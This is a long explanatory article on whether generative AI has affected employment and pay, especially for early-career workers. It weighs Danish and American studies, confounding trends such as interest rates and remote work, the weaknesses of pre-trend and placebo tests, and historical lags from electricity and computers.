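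Humlum and Vestergaard also asked non-users, and 99.5% said that chatbots had not affected their earnings. This makes a large, obvious effect on their pay unlikely. But non-users may not know whether chatbots made a pay rise smaller. The survey also covered only people who had jobs in these occupations, so it missed graduates who had failed to get one.

### Who adopts, and who cuts hiring in advance

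Firms that adopt AI might have grown faster or slower than other firms even without it. In Denmark, firms that encourage AI use tend to be younger and more productive. If AI reduced employment at these firms by 3%, but it would otherwise have grown by 3% more than at other firms, the estimated effect would be zero.

Some evidence weighs against this explanation of the Danish null. The firm characteristics that Humlum and Vestergaard could measure explain only 1.3% of the variation within occupations in whether employers encouraged AI use, so similar firms often made different choices. Workplaces that encouraged AI use and those that didn't also followed similar paths before ChatGPT. Neither fact rules out a difference that appeared later, such as a new product that led a firm both to hire and to try AI. Randomly assigning access to AI would deal with this, but nobody did that in these workplaces.

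Selection is a greater concern in an American study with a strongly positive result. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) measured adoption at 21,559 firms by their spending on AI through Ramp, which provides payment cards and pays bills for businesses. Employment at the heaviest spenders grew by about 10% after adoption, and entry-level employment by 12%. Light spenders saw no significant change. According to WICPA's *Research suggests jobs may be safer at companies that embrace AI* (2026), an article from an accountants' association, many adopters were fast-growing firms with venture capital funding. Such firms raise money to hire, and they might have grown almost as quickly without AI.

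Employers can also respond to AI before they use it. A law firm that expects software to review documents in two years may stop recruiting junior lawyers now, to avoid dismissing them later. If firms with and without chatbots do this equally, employment falls at both and the estimated effect is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard acknowledge that such anticipation would bias their estimates towards zero. Their null result concerns the use of chatbots, so it can't rule out job losses caused by employers' expectations of AI.

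### An American study with the opposite result

*Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) also compares adopters with non-adopters, and finds that adopters employed fewer junior workers. It uses LinkedIn profiles of about 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms. A firm counts as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for a "GenAI integrator", someone who builds generative AI into the firm's work or runs it there. By March 2025, 10,433 firms had done so, making up 3.7% of the firms but about 16% of employment.

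From 2015 to 2022, junior employment at adopting firms moved in parallel with junior employment at other firms. It began to fall behind in early 2023 and was about 9% lower after six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in its trend. The decline in junior employment came mainly from slower hiring, since junior workers at adopting firms became less likely to leave, relative to those at other firms.

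Hosseini and Lichtinger then compared junior with senior employment inside each firm and tested whether the gap widened more at adopters. A lost contract that reduced junior and senior employment by the same percentage would not affect this comparison. The relative decline in junior employment was again about 9%. They also tracked each firm from the date of its first integrator advertisement and found no significant difference from non-adopters in the eight quarters before it. Junior employment started falling about two quarters after the advertisement and was 8% lower after eight quarters. These checks make it harder to attribute the decline to a shock that happened to hit adopters in 2023.

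One possible reason the Danish study found no effect is that adoption means something different in the two studies. In Denmark, 43% of workers have an employer that encourages chatbots, which may involve little more than an email to staff. An American firm that hires a specialist has probably made a more serious commitment to changing how it works. Humlum and Vestergaard question how well job advertisements capture the use of such general tools. Hosseini and Lichtinger concede that their measure misses "silent" adoption, where employees use chatbots without any formal programme. They argue that this would make their estimate too small, because some of the firms they count as non-adopters are using AI.

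Chatbot use at workplaces that don't encourage it also weakens the Danish comparison. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up about 8% of employment in the 11 occupations, and Humlum and Vestergaard exclude any effect on this share larger than a third of a percentage point. A 9% fall in early-career employment would reduce the share to about 7.3%, a drop twice as large as their limit. But nearly half of the workers at workplaces that don't encourage chatbots use them, only 36 percentage points less than at workplaces that do. If 9% were the effect of going from no users to all users, a 36-point difference would reduce early-career employment by only 3%. The early-career share would then drop by about a quarter of a point, which is too small for the Danish data to exclude.

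Humlum and Vestergaard partly address this. Workers at the same firm sometimes disagree about whether it encourages chatbot use, which blurs the comparison. When the two economists used coworkers' reports to identify workplaces that encouraged it, the difference in use rose to 73 points, but they still found no effect on early-career employment.

The two studies also define junior workers differently. The Danish study uses age, while the American one uses a seniority score based on job title, work history and age. A 40-year-old who takes an entry-level job could count as junior only in the American data. LinkedIn profiles are less complete than official records, and people often update them late. Hosseini and Lichtinger downloaded the profiles again in April 2026 to capture late changes, and compared their sample with official statistics to check that its make-up had stayed stable. These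 differences could account for some of the gap, but it's hard to see how they would produce a decline only at adopters, only among juniors and only after 2022.

Both results could therefore be correct. Building AI into a firm's operations may reduce junior hiring, while encouraging staff to use a chatbot may not. If so, the Danish null result applies to encouraging chatbot use, the more common form of adoption in 2024, and may not hold as more firms build AI into their operations.

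### Can adopters account for the fall in early-career jobs?

Humlum and Vestergaard's strongest argument concerns the decline in early-career employment that has alarmed people in the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that the gap behind its 19% shortfall in this employment had widened steadily. Such studies compare occupations, so they can't show whether the jobs disappeared at firms that use AI. Humlum and Vestergaard found similar declines in Denmark in several of the occupations they studied, including software development, marketing and law, and they could separate workplaces that encourage chatbot use from those that don't.

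The early-career share of employment in the 11 occupations fell by about 0.6 percentage points between October 2022 and December 2024. Even if the decline at every encouraging workplace had been the largest that the confidence interval allows, rather than the near-zero estimate, adoption would account for 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. That is less than a quarter of the fall. The rest must have some other cause, unless AI reduced early-career employment at encouraging and non-encouraging workplaces alike.

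If junior workers are spread across firms like other workers, a 9% fall in junior employment at the American adopters, which have 16% of employment, lowers junior employment by only about 1.4% overall. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 19% shortfall, because it covers junior jobs of every kind and an earlier period. But firms that hire AI integrators still employ too few people to explain most of a shortfall that large, unless other firms are also cutting back because of AI.

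Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that the wider economy, or hiring freezes in anticipation of AI, may explain the Danish decline. Hosseini and Lichtinger also suspect that firms acted in anticipation, because junior hiring slowed within months of ChatGPT's release, before most firms could have automated much. They add that the decline may be temporary if firms overestimated what AI would soon be able to do. A hiring freeze in anticipation of AI would be an effect of AI on young workers, even at a firm where nobody had yet used a chatbot.

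## Could other trends be hiding an AI effect or imitating one?

Something other than AI may have caused most of Denmark's fall in early-career jobs, and American economists are debating whether the same is true in the United States. A confounding trend is a change that affects the same workers at the same time as AI. It can imitate an AI effect by harming workers exposed to AI, or hide one by helping them.

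### A 19% shortfall among young workers

The American dispute centres on records from ADP, a payroll company whose clients employ more than 26 million workers. In the August 2026 revision of their "Canaries" paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, all at firms that stayed in the records from January 2021 to June 2026. They found no economy-wide displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

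Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen since 2022 by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and risen by about 10% in the other three. If the exposed group had grown at the same rate as the others, its employment would be at 110% of its 2022 level instead of 89%, so the shortfall is 1 − 0.89/1.10, or 19%. Nearly half of the gap between the groups comes from growth in the comparison group, so 19% is not the share of exposed young workers' jobs that disappeared.

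By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the paper, 13% and then 16%, came from regressions that adjusted for changes at each firm, so they cannot be combined with the 19% figure to show a trend.

Several details fit an AI explanation. Experienced workers in exposed occupations show no comparable shortfall. The decline in young workers' employment comes from reduced hiring, not from more of them leaving their employers. It is concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks, while young workers' employment is flat or rising where people mostly use Claude as an aid.

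Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their results as descriptive facts, not estimates of what AI caused. Exposed and less exposed occupations had diverged before ChatGPT. The gap is also much larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth in ADP, but by only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. The survey's 95% interval, −5.5 to +1.1 points, includes zero, so its result is null. ADP's sample leans towards large firms, so some young people may have found similar jobs at firms outside it.

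Education is their most serious caveat. By June 2026, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 17.9 points in the ADP data, but it shrinks to 9.1 points when the economists control for the share of college graduates in each occupation. The standard error is 5.3 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from −19.5 to +1.3, which includes both zero and the full original gap.

Whether to control for education depends on why graduates' jobs are doing badly. If AI is best at the kind of knowledge that colleges teach, education is part of the mechanism by which AI harms those jobs, and controlling for it removes some of AI's effect. If the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared, education is a rival cause and the regression should control for it. But education can't be the only cause, because among occupations in which fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, those most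 exposed to AI lost young workers while the least exposed gained them.

### Did the decline begin too early?

AI cannot have caused a decline that started before firms had it. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used unemployment insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate the risk that a worker in each of 22 occupational groups was claiming. This risk is usually 20–80% lower in AI-exposed groups, such as computing, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. That gap began to narrow sharply in early 2022. Risk in the exposed groups then levelled off soon after ChatGPT's release, when an AI effect should have begun to raise it. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, became publicly available in June 2022, but it could hardly have affected office administrators and architects, whose risk also rose.

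Unemployment insurance doesn't cover graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues also analysed millions of LinkedIn profiles. Graduates of 2021 and 2022 were less likely than earlier classes to start out in the tenth of jobs most exposed to AI, and this gap appeared months before ChatGPT's release. The same classes were also under-represented in well-paid jobs, which suggests that graduate hiring was broadly weak. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over the past three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work in exposed occupations.

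Job advertisements show a similar pattern. Liberty Street Economics' *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor‑Market Effects of AI?* (2026), by economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, reports that advertisements for occupations more exposed to AI began to fall behind those for less exposed occupations before 2022. The gap shows no clear break after ChatGPT's release and has been stable since 2023. Within the more exposed occupations, advertisements for junior and senior jobs fell in parallel.

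Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept that the trends diverged early but attribute much of this to the pandemic. Young workers in the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on those in the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, a period when office staff could work from home. They had lost that lead by November 2022 and have since fallen about 17 points below the 2018–2019 level. The economists argue that a simple return to normal would have stopped at that level.

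The speed of the decline is less helpful to them. The decline averaged 0.45 points a month over the 29 months to November 2022 (13 points in total) and 0.40 points a month over the next 43 (17 points), so on average it did not accelerate after ChatGPT. Had the earlier rate continued, the further loss would have been about 19 points, which leaves no extra loss to attribute to AI. It is more natural to assume that the aftermath of a temporary boom would end at the pre-pandemic level, in which case all 17 points need explaining, but no data can show what would have happened without AI.

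The argument from timing also has a weakness. Frank and colleagues point out that AI has improved continuously and that employers respond to what they expect of it, so no single date separates "before AI" from "after AI". They conclude that ChatGPT's launch is a faulty natural experiment. If so, the lack of a break at that date is also weak evidence against an AI effect. Their finding that unemployment risk stopped rising after 2022 is stronger evidence, because a growing effect should eventually show whenever it started. But unemployment claims mostly record people who have lost jobs, so they could miss the decline in the payroll data, which comes from people who were never hired.

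### Could interest rates explain it?

The best-developed alternative explanation, from two economists at Google, is rising interest rates. In March 2022 the Federal Reserve, America's central bank, began its steepest series of rate rises in four decades. In *Looking for the Ladder*, Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026) found that job advertisements for the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022 and then fell sharply. About 38% of workers in those occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. The economists consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs.

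They also doubt that firms could have replaced junior staff so quickly. In software engineering and customer service, almost half of the decline in young workers' employment had happened by June 2023. ChatGPT Enterprise, the version with privacy and security assurances for companies, did not launch until that August. In late 2023, fewer than 6% of large American firms were using AI to produce goods or services.

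Their most original argument is that a general hiring freeze unrelated to AI would look like a cut aimed at entry-level jobs, because only the youngest age group would shrink. If an occupation with equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65 stops all hiring for a year and dismisses nobody, every worker grows a year older. The 25-year-olds leave the 22–25 age group and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group shrinks by 25%. Older age groups stay the same size because younger colleagues move up into them.

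The same arithmetic weakens the argument that a steadily widening gap must have a growing cause. Suppose an occupation hires 100 people a year, all aged 22, and they all stay. Hiring then falls by a fifth and remains at the lower level:

| Years after the fall in hiring | Workers aged 22–25 | Change from the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 400 | 0% |
| 1 | 380 | −5% |
| 2 | 360 | −10% |
| 3 | 340 | −15% |
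| 4 | 320 | −20% |
| 5 | 320 | −20% |

One drop in hiring produces four years of steady decline in employment. This could reconcile the New York Fed's stable gap in job advertisements with the widening gap in employment. It also helps tell the explanations apart, because a single drop in 2022 should stop widening the shortfall by about the end of 2026. In practice, the shortfall should level off sooner, because people also join at 23, 24 or 25 and some leave early. That makes the widening up to June 2026 somewhat more suggestive of a continuing cause. Brynjolfsson and colleagues now update the figures monthly on a public dashboard, which should soon show whether the widening has stopped.

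Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) respond to the interest-rate argument in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, reporting that occupations more exposed to AI tend to be less sensitive to interest rates. Construction, for example, is highly sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. In the August revision, controlling for this sensitivity changes the gap only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. But the sensitivity scores come from before 2020 and mainly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. Leaving out technology firms or computer occupations also makes little difference, which counts against the idea that a slump in technology hiring explains the whole gap.

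Tucker (2026), *You're (not) Hired*, a US Census Bureau working paper, supports part of this reply with independent administrative data on workers by industry and state. In the most exposed fifth of these industry–state groups, early-career employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, while it held steady in less exposed industries. Tucker attributes up to a quarter of the relative decline to monetary policy.

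Frank and colleagues reach a different answer. In their unemployment data, exposed occupations appear to do much worse after ChatGPT's launch, but the effect nearly disappears once they let the gap between more and less exposed occupations vary with the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Interest rates could therefore explain the pattern, but this result doesn't show that they did. The rate rose steeply during 2022 and 2023 and then stayed high for some time, so anything else that grew over the same months, including an effect of AI, would have moved with it. If a regression is set up so that this shared movement is attributed to interest rates, the result will be a null for AI whether or not AI had an effect.

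### How much is left for AI?

Unemployment claims, LinkedIn profiles and job advertisements provide good evidence that the decline began early, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues concede much of this. In their February reply, they report that the decline becomes significant only in 2024 once they adjust for overall changes at each firm. They accept that other factors at least partly caused the earlier losses.

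The concession also answers the objection that firms could not have adopted AI so fast, since by 2024 they had tools built for business. Tucker's finding that hiring fell immediately after ChatGPT's release is harder to explain by adoption. Employers may have cut hiring in anticipation of AI, or another shock may have hit at about the same time.

The evidence for the later decline is weaker than it was in February. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied their original sample rules to the new data, the within-firm decline for the most exposed fifth shrank from about 11% to about 5% and was no longer statistically significant. The decline for the next most exposed fifth remained at 10% or more. If AI were the main cause, one would expect the most exposed workers to do worst.

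The choice of comparison can change the conclusion even when the data are the same. In *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, an analysis for the Dallas Fed, Dodini and Smith used the same database of advertisements as their New York colleagues and another exposure measure from Anthropic. But they compared occupations within the same industry, which removes slumps that affect a whole industry. For each 10-point difference in the share of tasks AI can automate, Texas advertisements fell by 5% by the end of 2023 and by about 8% by early 2025, and national results were similar. Dodini and Smith attribute this to AI, but their comparison can't remove a shock that hit one occupation in every industry, such as a correction after firms everywhere hired too many programmers.

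Remote work is similarly hard to separate from AI, because many jobs exposed to AI can also be done from home. Lambert and Schindler found that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakened greatly once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on the ADP records and found that the link with AI exposure remained while the link with remote work faded.

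Neither interest rates nor AI therefore seems enough to explain the decline alone. Most plausibly, other causes started it and AI has added to it, probably more since 2024, by an amount nobody has yet measured well. The 19% is not an estimate of AI's effect, which could be larger if other trends have been helping exposed workers.

### When a favourable trend hides harm

AI-exposed workers differ from others in ways that often protect them. Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, found that pay varies more within highly exposed occupations. About two-thirds of that association disappeared when they adjusted for typical pay and compared occupations only within the same broad group. Exposure scores therefore partly measure how professional the work is, so anything that helps educated professionals will make AI look less harmful. The 13 points that exposed young workers gained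 early in the pandemic would have hidden a loss of the same size.

Spending on AI can have a similar effect. Companies that build AI systems need software engineers, and their suppliers and investors need accountants and lawyers, all of whom are in exposed occupations. Suppose this demand adds 3% to employment in exposed occupations while employers' use of AI removes 3%:

| Source of change in employment | Comparison occupations | Exposed occupations |
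|---|---|---|
| General growth | +2% | +2% |
| Demand from AI investment | 0% | +3% |
| Replacement of workers by AI | 0% | −3% |
| Total | +2% | +2% |

Suppose AI has replaced 3% of workers in exposed occupations, while investment in AI has raised employment in those occupations by 3%. A difference-in-differences study would estimate an effect of zero. If the exposed occupations have a million workers, the study would miss the replacement of 30,000 of them. Zero would still be correct as an estimate of AI's net effect on employment so far, but it would be misleading about the future, because the investment may slow while the replaced jobs stay gone. Employment in exposed occupations would then drop by 3% relative to the others, and researchers might date the harm to a year in which AI replaced nobody new. If the 3% gain came from something unrelated to AI, such as growing demand for professional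 services, zero would be wrong even as an estimate of the net effect.

The national survey that seemed to contradict the payroll data provides an example. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues restricted it to full-time employees like those in ADP, they again found a small overall gap between the most and least exposed young workers, of −1.9 points between 2022 and 2024. But the gap was −21 points in professional services, information and finance, close to ADP's −23, and +25 points in education, health and public administration. The total therefore hides a large decline in the sectors with the most office work. Part of the +25 comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights its respondents, and the figure falls to +11 in the unweighted counts.

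### Why passing a test for earlier trends proves little

Researchers usually check whether exposed and comparison groups moved together before ChatGPT by estimating the gap between them in each earlier period. Many find no significant earlier trend and treat this as support for their main result. But this is itself a null result, and the test behind it may have very little power to detect a trend.

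Suppose a favourable trend raises employment in exposed occupations by 0.5 points a year relative to the comparison group, both before and after ChatGPT's release. If AI reduces employment in those occupations by 1.5 points over the three years after the release, the two changes cancel and the average study estimates an effect of zero. A test for a trend in the three years before the release would detect it only 32% of the time if the standard error of each three-year change is 1 point. The test could reliably detect only trends of at least 2.8 points over three years, almost twice the size of the AI effect.

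The economist Jonathan Roth has shown that selecting only the studies that pass the test makes the bias worse. The test and the main estimate both measure change from the last figure before ChatGPT. When exposed employment is rising, a study is most likely to pass if that figure is too low by chance, because this hides the rise. The same low figure makes the change after ChatGPT look too large. In the example, if the errors in each period's figure are independent and equally large, the bias averages 1.5 points across all studies and about 1.8 among those that pass.

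A failed test means that the simple comparison can't isolate an effect of AI, not that there was no effect. A study is more informative if it reports the range of earlier trends that the data allow and checks whether its conclusion would hold if the largest of them had continued.

### Placebo dates and synthetic comparison groups

Another check is to pretend that ChatGPT came out on some earlier date and repeat the analysis using only data from before its real release. Any "AI effect" at the false date must have another cause. Iscenko and Curto Millet in effect found one in early 2020, when job advertisements for exposed occupations also fell further than those for other occupations, though generative AI could not have been responsible. Repeating the analysis with many false dates shows how often gaps of a given size appear without AI. If 5 out of 20 false dates produce a 5% gap, a 5% gap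 after November 2022 is not unusual.

Researchers who report a null can reverse this test by deleting 3% of exposed jobs from the older data and checking whether their method finds the loss. Neither version of the test helps with a shock that happened only once, at about the same time as ChatGPT's release.

A placebo can also be a group that AI should not affect. Frank and colleagues found no shortfall among recent graduates in the least exposed tenth of jobs, which makes a general fault in the LinkedIn data less likely. Experienced workers provide a similar check in the payroll study, but a less convincing one, because an ordinary hiring freeze would spare them too.

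Synthetic difference-in-differences tries to correct for earlier trends instead of only detecting them. It weights the comparison occupations so that their combined earlier trend resembles that of the exposed occupations. Suppose that before ChatGPT, unemployment was falling by 0.3 points a year in an exposed occupation and by 0.4 in one comparison occupation, and was flat in another. The simple average of the two comparison occupations fell by 0.2 points a year, but putting 75% of the weight on the one with falling unemployment gives a fall of 0.3, which matches the exposed occupation. If both comparison occupations continue as before while unemployment in the exposed one falls by only 0.1 points the next year, the weighted average implies that AI added 0.2 points to unemployment, whereas the simple average implies only 0.1.

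The method also gives more weight to the earlier months that best predict how the comparison occupations fared later. It chooses all its weights without using the exposed group's results after ChatGPT's release, so it does not subtract part of a gradual AI effect, whereas a trend line fitted to the whole period can.

Correcting for earlier trends can change an estimate substantially. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (Chen, Kane and colleagues, 2025) compared occupations with above-median and below-median exposure to AI, using American survey data from 2010 to August 2025. Ordinary difference-in-differences suggested that AI had raised unemployment by 1.2 percentage points, with a standard error of only 0.2. But the two groups had clearly been on different trends before ChatGPT. With synthetic comparison groups, the average estimate fell to 0.2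 points, so most of the original estimate had come from the choice of comparison group, despite its small standard error.

The estimated effect on pay hardly changed, falling from $96 to $89 a week in 2010 dollars. AI may still not be the cause, because matching the past cannot remove the effect of a later change. In April 2024, the survey changed how it records very high pay. Instead of capping weekly earnings at $2,884, it now replaces the highest earnings with the average for the top 3% of earners. Exposed occupations tend to pay more, so the new method could have raised their recorded earnings most, and Chen and colleagues found that exposed workers' pay rose most sharply in 2024 and 2025.

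## How long would a large effect take to appear?

Even a study with a huge sample and a perfect comparison group would find nothing if it ended before AI's effect appeared. The time between adopting AI and a change in a measured outcome is called the lag. People who expect a large effect often respond to a null result by saying it is too early to tell. They are sometimes right, but people could defend any forecast this way, whatever the evidence. The strength of this response depends on how long the lag could plausibly be.

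### The steps between a new model and a statistic

Six things have to happen before a new AI capability affects official figures. A company releases it, people adopt it, they come to use it for a substantial part of their work, and employers reorganise around it. Employment or pay then changes, and statisticians publish the change.

Workers have widely adopted recent generations of AI within months of release. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) estimates when each generation was released and when workers began to use it widely. The gap was four months for chatbots, from November 2022 to March 2023, and also four months for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It was eight months for agents, which carry out tasks of many steps on their own and came into wide use in January 2026. The dates of wide use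 are judgements based on events such as product launches. But in a survey the paper cites, the share of workers who reported using generative AI at work averaged 45% across 143 occupations between August 2025 and May 2026.

Workers who use AI can extend it to more of their tasks even after adoption has levelled off. Suppose 45% of workers use AI for a fifth of their tasks, and it saves them a quarter of the time those tasks take. That saves 0.45 × 0.2 × 0.25, or 2.25%, of all working time. If nobody else adopts AI but its users extend it to three-fifths of their tasks, the saving triples to 6.75%.

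The last two steps also add delays. A single cut in hiring, for example, can keep reducing young workers' employment for four years. Publication can take weeks or years. The American household survey comes out within weeks, although a shutdown stopped the government from collecting it for October 2025. The Danish results for December 2024 came out in 2026.

### Electric motors, computers and Chinese imports

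Reorganisation has often been the slowest step. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that total factor productivity in manufacturing, which is output relative to inputs of capital and labour, then grew by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5% a year. Electricity already supplied just over half of factory power in 1919, so an economist studying its effect that year would have found widespread adoption but little gain in productivity.

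At first, most factories used electricity in much the same way as steam. In the "group drive" system, one large motor turned a shaft that drove a group of machines. The larger savings came from "unit drive", in which each machine had its own motor. Owners could then build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order the work required. But it didn't pay to replace an old factory that still worked, and electricity from central power stations became much cheaper only after 1914.

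David and Wright attribute the surge in productivity to electricity and a change in the labor market together. Mass immigration from Europe ended at about the time of the surge, and after 1920 industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to prices, than a decade earlier. The years from the 1880s to the 1920s therefore don't isolate electricity's lag. Not every country waited as long, either. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electric power about as much as American ones.

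Computers are the second precedent. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle now known as the Solow paradox. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contributions to labor productivity growth*, output per hour in American business grew by 3.0% a year from 1960 to 1973, but by only 1.1% from 1973 to 1981 and 1.7% from 1981 to 1997. From 1997 to 2005 it grew by 3.3% a year, which left it about 13% higher in 2005 than if the previous rate had continued.

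One explanation of the paradox is that there were still few computers. Computers and related office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, about 5% in 1985 and nearly 14% in 1990. Even a very useful technology has little effect on national productivity when it provides only 5% of those services.

The statistics caused a further delay. In 1995, the president's economic advisers forecast productivity growth of 1.2% a year up to 2002, according to *Productivity Measurement and Monetary Policymaking During the 1990s* (Anderson and Kliesen, 2005). The first data for 1995 and 1996 matched this forecast, but revised data later showed that growth had begun to rise before 1995. Many observers accepted the change only after it had lasted through the 2001 recession, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. So the null result in the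 first published figures was partly a measurement error, and most economists took about six years to agree on what had happened. Estimates that Anderson and Kliesen review imply that information technology caused around two-thirds of the acceleration.

The third precedent, the "China shock", shows that jobs can disappear without a long reorganisation. American manufacturers lost orders to cheaper Chinese competitors without having to adopt anything themselves. The economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports. Yet national unemployment was only 4.6% in 2007, and their paper didn't appear until 2013. They found the effect by comparing local labour markets, which, as Brookings notes, varied dramatically in their exposure to the imports.

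AI could eliminate jobs in the same way, if firms that use it take customers from firms that don't, but the effect might be harder to find. The Brookings review calls it encouraging that exposed office jobs are not especially concentrated in particular places, because people who lose them may find similar work nearby. But this also means that places would differ less in their job losses, and researchers used such differences to detect the damage from Chinese imports.

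### How investment can hide early gains

Effects also appear late because official statistics miss much of the work of reorganising. Suppose a company has 100 workers who each produce one unit a year. It moves five of them off production for a year to redesign its procedures around AI, while AI makes the other 95 workers 3% more productive. The next year, all 100 are back in production and each produces 10% more than at the start.

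| | Before AI | Redesign year | Following year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units produced | 100 | 97.9 | 110 |
| Redesign work, in units of equal cost | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Total output | 100 | 102.9 | 110 |

National accounts count the units but generally not the redesign. They would show productivity falling by 2% and then jumping by 12%, when it really rose by 3% and then by 7%. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named this pattern after the measured line, which dips before it rises. When they adjusted for unmeasured investment linked to research, software and computer hardware, total factor productivity was 11.3% above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9% above it at the end of 2017. The equivalent effect for AI was then small but growing.

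The J-curve can explain a null result on productivity better than one on jobs, because the five people redesigning procedures are still on the payroll and an employment survey counts them correctly. If the company hires extra people for the redesign, its employment rises for a while, which could offset early job losses elsewhere. The theory is easy to misuse, since anyone can attribute a disappointing productivity figure to hidden investment. Supporting that explanation requires evidence beyond weak productivity, such as heavy spending by firms on training and redesign.

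### A null result excludes combinations of size and lag

New technologies often spread along a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as it approaches its final level. If an effect follows such a curve, its size after *t* years is

effect = final effect / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

where *m* is the midpoint, the year in which the effect reaches half its final size, and *k* sets the speed. If the effect takes eight years to go from 10% to 90% of its final size, *k* is about 0.55.

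Suppose AI will eventually change its users' pay by 10%. If the effect reaches half that size in year 3, it is already about 3.7% after two years, so a study like the Danish one, which ruled out effects above 2% at that point, rules out this scenario. If the effect doesn't reach half that size until year 8, it is only about 0.4% after two years, and the same study does not rule it out.

Even the first case is closer than it looks. A logistic curve never starts at exactly zero, and this one puts the effect at 1.6% on the day of launch. Difference-in-differences subtracts any gap that exists at the start, so the study would see a change of just over 2%. The 3% limit that is safer for gradual effects would not exclude it. The table counts only the change since launch, and gives the latest midpoint that a 2% limit excludes:

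| Final effect | Limit holds after 2 years | Limit holds after 4 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None excluded | Year 4.0 |
| 10% | Year 3.1 | Year 6.2 |
| 20% | Year 5.0 | Year 7.7 |
| 50% | Year 7.0 | Year 9.6 |

A 2% limit after two years does not rule out a final effect of 5% that arrives this gradually, or even one of 50% if the midpoint is in year 8. Two more years of null results with the same precision would rule out much more. However, the curve is an assumption, and a sudden change, such as many firms replacing a department in the same year, could follow several years with no effect.

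### The AI being studied has changed

The formula also assumes that AI stays the same while its effect grows, but workers who used AI in 2026 had very different tools from those who used it in 2023. The Danish pay records end a month before reasoning models came into wide use, according to Dominski and colleagues, so the null result from those records concerns chatbots.

Most exposure scores are fixed at one date. Dominski and colleagues scored each American occupation at four stages of AI: machine learning before generative AI, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. They split 19,281 work tasks into about 99,000 smaller ones and had three language models rate each one for every stage. The models rated how much time AI could save, whether it could finish the work alone, and whether people would keep an advantage. On a 100-point scale, the average occupation's score rose from 12 to 27, then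 36, then 45. More than half of that increase came after the chatbot stage.

The three economists then used the household survey to compare employment in the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, roughly the gap between the average office job and the average computer job, total employment fell by 1.9%. The 95% interval ran from −4.7% to +1.0%, so the result is null. But the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8%, with an interval from roughly −12% to −4%. These workers hold about a quarter of the jobs, so their decline alone would reduce total employment by about 2%, almost exactly the estimated total decline.

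The decline among young workers was 3–5% in three-year comparisons ending in 2025 and about 8% in those ending in 2026. An effect that grew as AI improved would produce this pattern, but chance could too. Most of the change happened in a single quarter, when the estimate went from −3.2% to −8.2%. Each figure has a standard error of about 2.7 points, so if their errors are independent, the gap between them is only 1.3 times its own standard error. A second method, which raises each occupation's score as each generation of AI comes into use, put the decline at 3.5% before 2025 and 4.4% from then on. Agents had been in wide use for only two quarters when the data ended. The occupations most exposed to agents were also nearly the same as those most exposed to reasoning models, so their effects are hard to separate.

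Dominski and colleagues ran a placebo test comparing the four quarters up to September 2022 with the same quarters three years earlier. Young workers' employment in the occupations that AI would later affect most had fallen by 0.7%, a null result with an interval from −4.7% to +3.3%. An earlier trend can't easily explain a decline of 8%, but it could explain much of the 3–5% decline in the comparisons ending in 2025. The test also can't detect a cause that began later. When they controlled for how common remote work was in each occupation, the decline shrank by a third to a half. They don't claim to have isolated the effect of AI.

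### Will AI take as long as electricity did?

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that how fast people and organisations change will determine when society feels the effects. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They don't treat such delays as permanent, and want researchers to ask how drug testing could become faster. A long lag also doesn't imply a small effect. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, counts electricity, which had large effects, as a "normal" technology too.

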